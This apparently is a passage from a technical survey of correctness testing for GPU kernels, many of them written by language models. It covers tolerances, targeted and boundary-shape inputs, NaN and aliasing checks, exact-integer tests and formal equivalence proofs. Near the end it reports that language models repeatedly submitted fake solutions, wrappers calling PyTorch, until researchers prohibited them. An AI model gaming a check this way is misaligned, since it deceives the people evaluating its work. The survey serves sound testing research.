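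When all inputs have the same sign, the error stays within this tolerance unless the result overflows, because the result grows with the terms. The worst-case error of 4,096 fp32 additions is 0.024% of the result, compared with an rtol of 1%.

For mixed signs, a smaller tolerance lowers the limit on the scaling factor. At a tolerance of 10^-4, the same estimate gives a limit of about 3. The limit is also lower if the tester scales both inputs of a matrix product, because each term then grows with the square of the factor. Scaling both inputs by 17, for example, multiplies each term by about 300.

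Du and colleagues also tested a fuzzer (a program that generates random test cases) that they reconstructed from Sarkar's description. It drew magnitudes spanning six powers of ten and rejected correct kernels 107 times. Sarkar's own tool may not have this problem, because by default it draws values uniformly between −10 and 10 (Sarkar, 2026, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*).

Du and colleagues made a similar mistake themselves. They first guessed that Zhang and colleagues had multiplied standard normal values by 10,000 to get their large inputs, when the actual factor was 3, and saw correct kernels fail.

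To avoid such false alarms, the tester can run a known-correct kernel on every new input before using that input to test other kernels. The known-correct kernel should add in a different order from the reference, or the check may miss inputs that cause false alarms.

Some faults show up only on difficult inputs, so the tester should not discard every input that the correct kernel fails. Shi found that RMSNorm's backward pass, compared with a PyTorch reference, needs 20 times the usual tolerance on rows whose mean square is close to ε. But these rows also reveal a misplaced ε, so the tester should keep them and give them their own tolerance. With an fp64 reference, a different kind of input needed the largest tolerance, so after changing the reference the tester has to check again which inputs need their own tolerance.

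### Choosing inputs or tightening the tolerance

Zhang and colleagues changed both the inputs and the tolerance, so they could not tell how many of the additional failures each change caused. Du and colleagues measured the two effects separately, using 8,215 mutants from 235 tasks. The complete protocol detected 8.5 percentage points more mutants than KernelBench's official check. The scaled inputs contributed 4.0 points, and the tighter fp32 tolerance contributed 4.5.

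The scalings add little test coverage because they change only the size and sign of the numbers. The tensors keep the same shapes, so the code that handles partly filled blocks still never runs.

Choosing inputs separately for each task raised detection much more, even with the tolerance left at 10^-2. Du and colleagues recorded which inputs detected which mutants. They then built a test set for each task by repeatedly adding the input that caught the most mutants still undetected. For the held-out results, they chose inputs using half of each task's mutants and counted detections among the other half:

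| Inputs per task | All mutants detected | Held-out mutants detected |
|---|---|---|
| Five random draws | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| One chosen input | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| Two chosen inputs | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| Three chosen inputs | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Five chosen inputs | 100.0% | 96.6% |

The results for all mutants overstate the detection rate, because the experiment counted only mutants that at least one available input could detect. The held-out mutants are a fairer test, but they are still variations of the same kernels, so detection could be lower for a kernel written in another style.

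The best pair of inputs usually consists of one ordinary random input and one aimed at a particular kind of fault. 90 mutants failed only on ordinary random inputs. Other inputs can hide faults. For example, if most of a tensor is zero, a kernel that reads from the wrong position will usually read another zero.

A language model wrote the targeted inputs. Du and colleagues tested what information it needed by asking it for inputs that would catch 1,154 mutants missed by the official test. Its inputs caught 42.9% when it was given only a warning that tests may miss subtle bugs. They caught 61.0% when it was given a list of fault types and safe magnitudes, although it also had more attempts per task in that setting. When it was shown some of the actual faults, its inputs caught fewer, 57.3%, possibly because it designed them too narrowly around those examples.

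### Tensor shapes

Sarkar divides the bugs in his experiments into two groups. Some, such as a GELU without its factor of 0.5, appear at essentially every shape, so they pass only if the tolerance is too loose. Others appear only at boundary shapes, such as those where a row doesn't fill its block.

The faulty softmax described earlier is in the second group. It fills unused positions in a block with 0 instead of −∞. Since e^0 is 1, each unused position adds 1 to the sum that the kernel divides by. The output is correct for a row of 256 elements, which leaves no position unused, but a row of 3 elements in a block of 4 has one extra term in its sum.

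Sarkar then compared ways of generating inputs, using 10 buggy kernels and 16 correct ones:

| Inputs | Buggy runs detected | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Row lengths of 128, 256 and 512 | 64% | 0% |
| Default mixture of lengths | 71% | 0% |
| Row lengths of 1, 3 and 7 | 78% | 0% |
| Default lengths, with 5% of values replaced by NaN, infinity or 0 | 94% | 73% |
| Default lengths, with extreme values, NaN and infinity | 99% | 94% |

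The last two rows are misleading because Sarkar's checker counted any NaN in the output as a failure, even where the reference also returned NaN. This explains the false alarms. It also inflates the detection rates, because a buggy kernel could fail for handling NaN correctly rather than for its bug.

Small shapes can hide bugs as well. One of Sarkar's attention kernels omits a division by √D, where D is the length of each vector. This bug has no effect when D is 1, which is probably why tests with the boundary shapes detected it in only 25% of runs, compared with 50% for the default mixture.

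Sarkar inserted all the bugs himself, basing them on documented mistakes by language models. His percentages therefore compare ways of testing and don't measure how often generated kernels contain either kind of bug.

*Characterizing Real-World Bugs in Tile Programs for Automated Bug Detection* (2026) recommends testing sizes just below, at and just above the tile size, such as 31, 32 and 33 for a tile of 32. It also recommends testing dimensions of 1 and unusual memory layouts.

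Zhang and colleagues keep shapes fixed because writing a kernel for one shape is a legitimate optimization. If the task states which shapes a kernel must support, the tester can look for boundaries within that range without penalizing that optimization.

### Checks without a threshold

Some properties of an output are either right or wrong, so checking them requires no tolerance. Shah and Shrestha checked several such properties in 2,638 Triton kernels from a public training set, whose own pipeline had accepted them all. Of these kernels, 1,043 (39.5%) failed at least one check or did not run. KernelBench's older test, with a tolerance of 10^-2, accepted 958 of the 1,043.

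**NaN and infinity.** Shah and Shrestha place NaNs and infinities in the input and then apply the rule described earlier, that they must appear at the same positions in both outputs. Infinities must also have the same signs. A ReLU kernel that uses CUDA's standard maximum function can fail this check, because that function ignores NaN and returns 0 when given NaN and 0, while PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN.

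This check accounts for most of the failures Shah and Shrestha report. It rejected 868 kernels, and without it the failure rate falls from 39.5% to 8.7%. A kernel's author may not have intended to support such inputs, but Shah and Shrestha reply that each kernel is presented as a replacement for a specific PyTorch operation, and that hiding a NaN during training turns a visible error into silent data corruption. That is a good reason to require the check for training kernels. For other uses, the specification should state whether NaNs matter.

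NaNs can also show which inputs each output depends on. *Emulating DGEMM and ZGEMM with INT8 Matrix Engines on Intel Arc GPUs* (2026) reports that a NaN or infinity in an input matrix produces NaNs throughout the affected row or column of the product. A kernel that reads the wrong row would put the NaNs in the wrong place.

**Repeatability.** Shah and Shrestha use the same check as Wafer, running each input five times. It catches output that depends on values left in memory, as well as many race conditions, where the result depends on which thread finishes first. But the output of a kernel that uses atomic additions can legitimately vary between runs, so a mismatch is a fault only if the specification requires repeatable results.

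**Buffer aliasing.** One matrix multiplication kernel returned the same block of memory on every call, so each new result overwrote the previous one. Shah and Shrestha attribute its recorded 4.04x speedup to this reuse. Comparing one output at a time can't reveal the overwriting, so the tester has to call the kernel on two different inputs, keep both outputs, and check that the second call did not change the first output.

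### Inputs that cause no rounding

Comparing ordinary values requires a tolerance only because the arithmetic rounds. For matrix multiplication, the tester can choose inputs that cause no rounding.

*CUDA-L2* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test fp16 kernels written by a language model. The test fills both matrices with random zeros and ones, so each output counts the positions where both inputs are 1. fp16 represents every integer up to 2,048 exactly. Because the terms are never negative, no partial sum can exceed the final one, so even an fp16 accumulator makes no error if the result stays below 2,048. The test requires exact equality for outputs below 2,048 and ignores larger ones.

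With −1 as a third possible value, a running total could pass 2,048, lose precision, and then return to a smaller number. Fractions lower the limit for exact fp16 sums to 1,024 if one matrix contains halves, and to 512 if both do, because the products then include quarters. Su and colleagues, however, give 1,024 for the second case.

An fp32 accumulator removes most of these restrictions, because it holds every integer up to 2^24. A sum of 4,096 terms, each −1, 0 or 1, is exact in any order, and truncation in tensor cores discards no nonzero bits. Even the fp8 instructions on Hopper GPUs, which keep only 13 fraction bits, are exact for totals of this size. Rounding happens only in the final store, so the output must match bit for bit a reference rounded once to the same format.

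The density of ones determines which faults the test can detect. In the running example, with 4,096 terms and a bf16 output:

- If about 18% of each matrix is ones, the outputs are around 128, where bf16 represents every integer. A kernel that skips one product is then wrong by exactly 1 in about one output in 32. With normal inputs, rounding in the store could hide the same fault.
- If half of each matrix is ones, the outputs are around 1,024. A sequential bf16 accumulator stops at 256, so the test detects it easily.

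NVIDIA's CUTLASS library, a collection of building blocks for matrix kernels, supports this kind of test. Its functions for filling tensors with random numbers can limit the number of fractional bits, so every element is an integer or an exact fraction.

Powers of two are useful for testing scales because multiplying by them changes only a number's exponent, unless the result overflows or underflows. *Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic* (2026) compares kernels that apply the scales to every term with kernels that apply them once after the sum. It proves that the two agree bit for bit within a range of scales. In GPU tests, they agreed on all 65,536 random blocks within that range for each summation order, and differed on 99.8% of blocks outside it. The random blocks never came near the point where the first difference occurs, so testing alone would not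 have located that point.

Exact inputs can't reveal faults in rounding. TF32 and fp8 represent 0 and 1 exactly, so a kernel that silently converts its inputs to either format still passes a test on zeros and ones. A kernel that truncates its output instead of rounding it also passes if the output needs no rounding. Exponentials and most divisions don't have exact results. A kernel that passes on exact inputs therefore still needs a test with a tolerance on ordinary random inputs.

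### Proofs that two kernels are equivalent

No practical set of test inputs covers everything a kernel might do. Martínez and Sorensen note that a kernel could compute softmax correctly except when its input contains a particular hidden value. A formal proof would cover that case because it applies to every input. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, which automatically checks whether two kernels are equivalent. It handles matrix multiplication, convolution and several forms of attention.

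Many proofs treat a kernel's numbers as exact real numbers, so the order of addition doesn't matter. Martínez and Sorensen used language models to write verified solutions to all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks in Kuiper, a framework that checks a proof before producing CUDA code. For 14 tasks, including ReLU, the proofs guarantee the exact floating-point result. For the other 86, including matrix multiplication and softmax, they guarantee only that the output approximates the correct real number, with no limit on the error.

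*RESOLVE* (2026) uses the same notion of approximation. If x approximates r and y approximates s, then the rounded sum of x and y approximates r + s, however large the rounding error. By this rule, the bf16 loop that adds 1,024 ones and returns 256 is correct. The specification must also name the exact function that the kernel computes, because any output would pass if it only had to approximate some matrix.

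A proof that a kernel matches its reference over the real numbers rules out missing terms, swapped indices and deleted operations for every input the proof covers, but does not establish the kernel's numerical accuracy. *LARK* (2026) produces such proofs in the proof language Lean. Its guarantee excludes rounding, overflow, accumulation order and approximate instructions, and it tests floating-point behaviour separately.

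Martínez and Sorensen give an example of two kernels that can't be distinguished by such a proof because both satisfy the same specification. The first, a simple matrix-vector kernel that added about a million products from left to right, failed KernelBench's test with a largest difference of 53.5. After they changed it to Kahan summation, which tracks the rounding error and corrects for it, the difference fell to about 0.03.

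They describe the outputs as being of order one, but with KernelBench's usual inputs between 0 and 1, each output would be around 262,000. The difference of 53.5 would then be about 0.02% of the output, twice the tolerance of 10^-4, and 0.03 would be the gap between adjacent fp32 values of that size.

The same applies to reduced precision. Triton's matrix multiplication rounds fp32 inputs to TF32 by default. Five generated Triton kernels failed at a tolerance of 10^-4 because of this rounding and passed when Martínez and Sorensen selected full fp32, although the two settings are identical over the real numbers.

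A proof is also only as reliable as its specification and the software that checks and compiles it. On the 100 tasks, the language models repeatedly submitted fake solutions, such as wrappers that called PyTorch, until the researchers prohibited them. A person still reviewed every specification.

Other methods reason about the floating-point values themselves. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) does so with Lean and the program verifier VerCors. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) determines from compiled code whether two kernels return identical bits, and applies the method to tens of thousands of versions from an autotuner, a program that searches for the fastest settings. A new kernel that adds in a different order would fail a check for identical bits. But once a tester has accepted one kernel using a tolerance, any version proven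 bitwise equivalent to it needs no further numerical test, because its outputs are the same.
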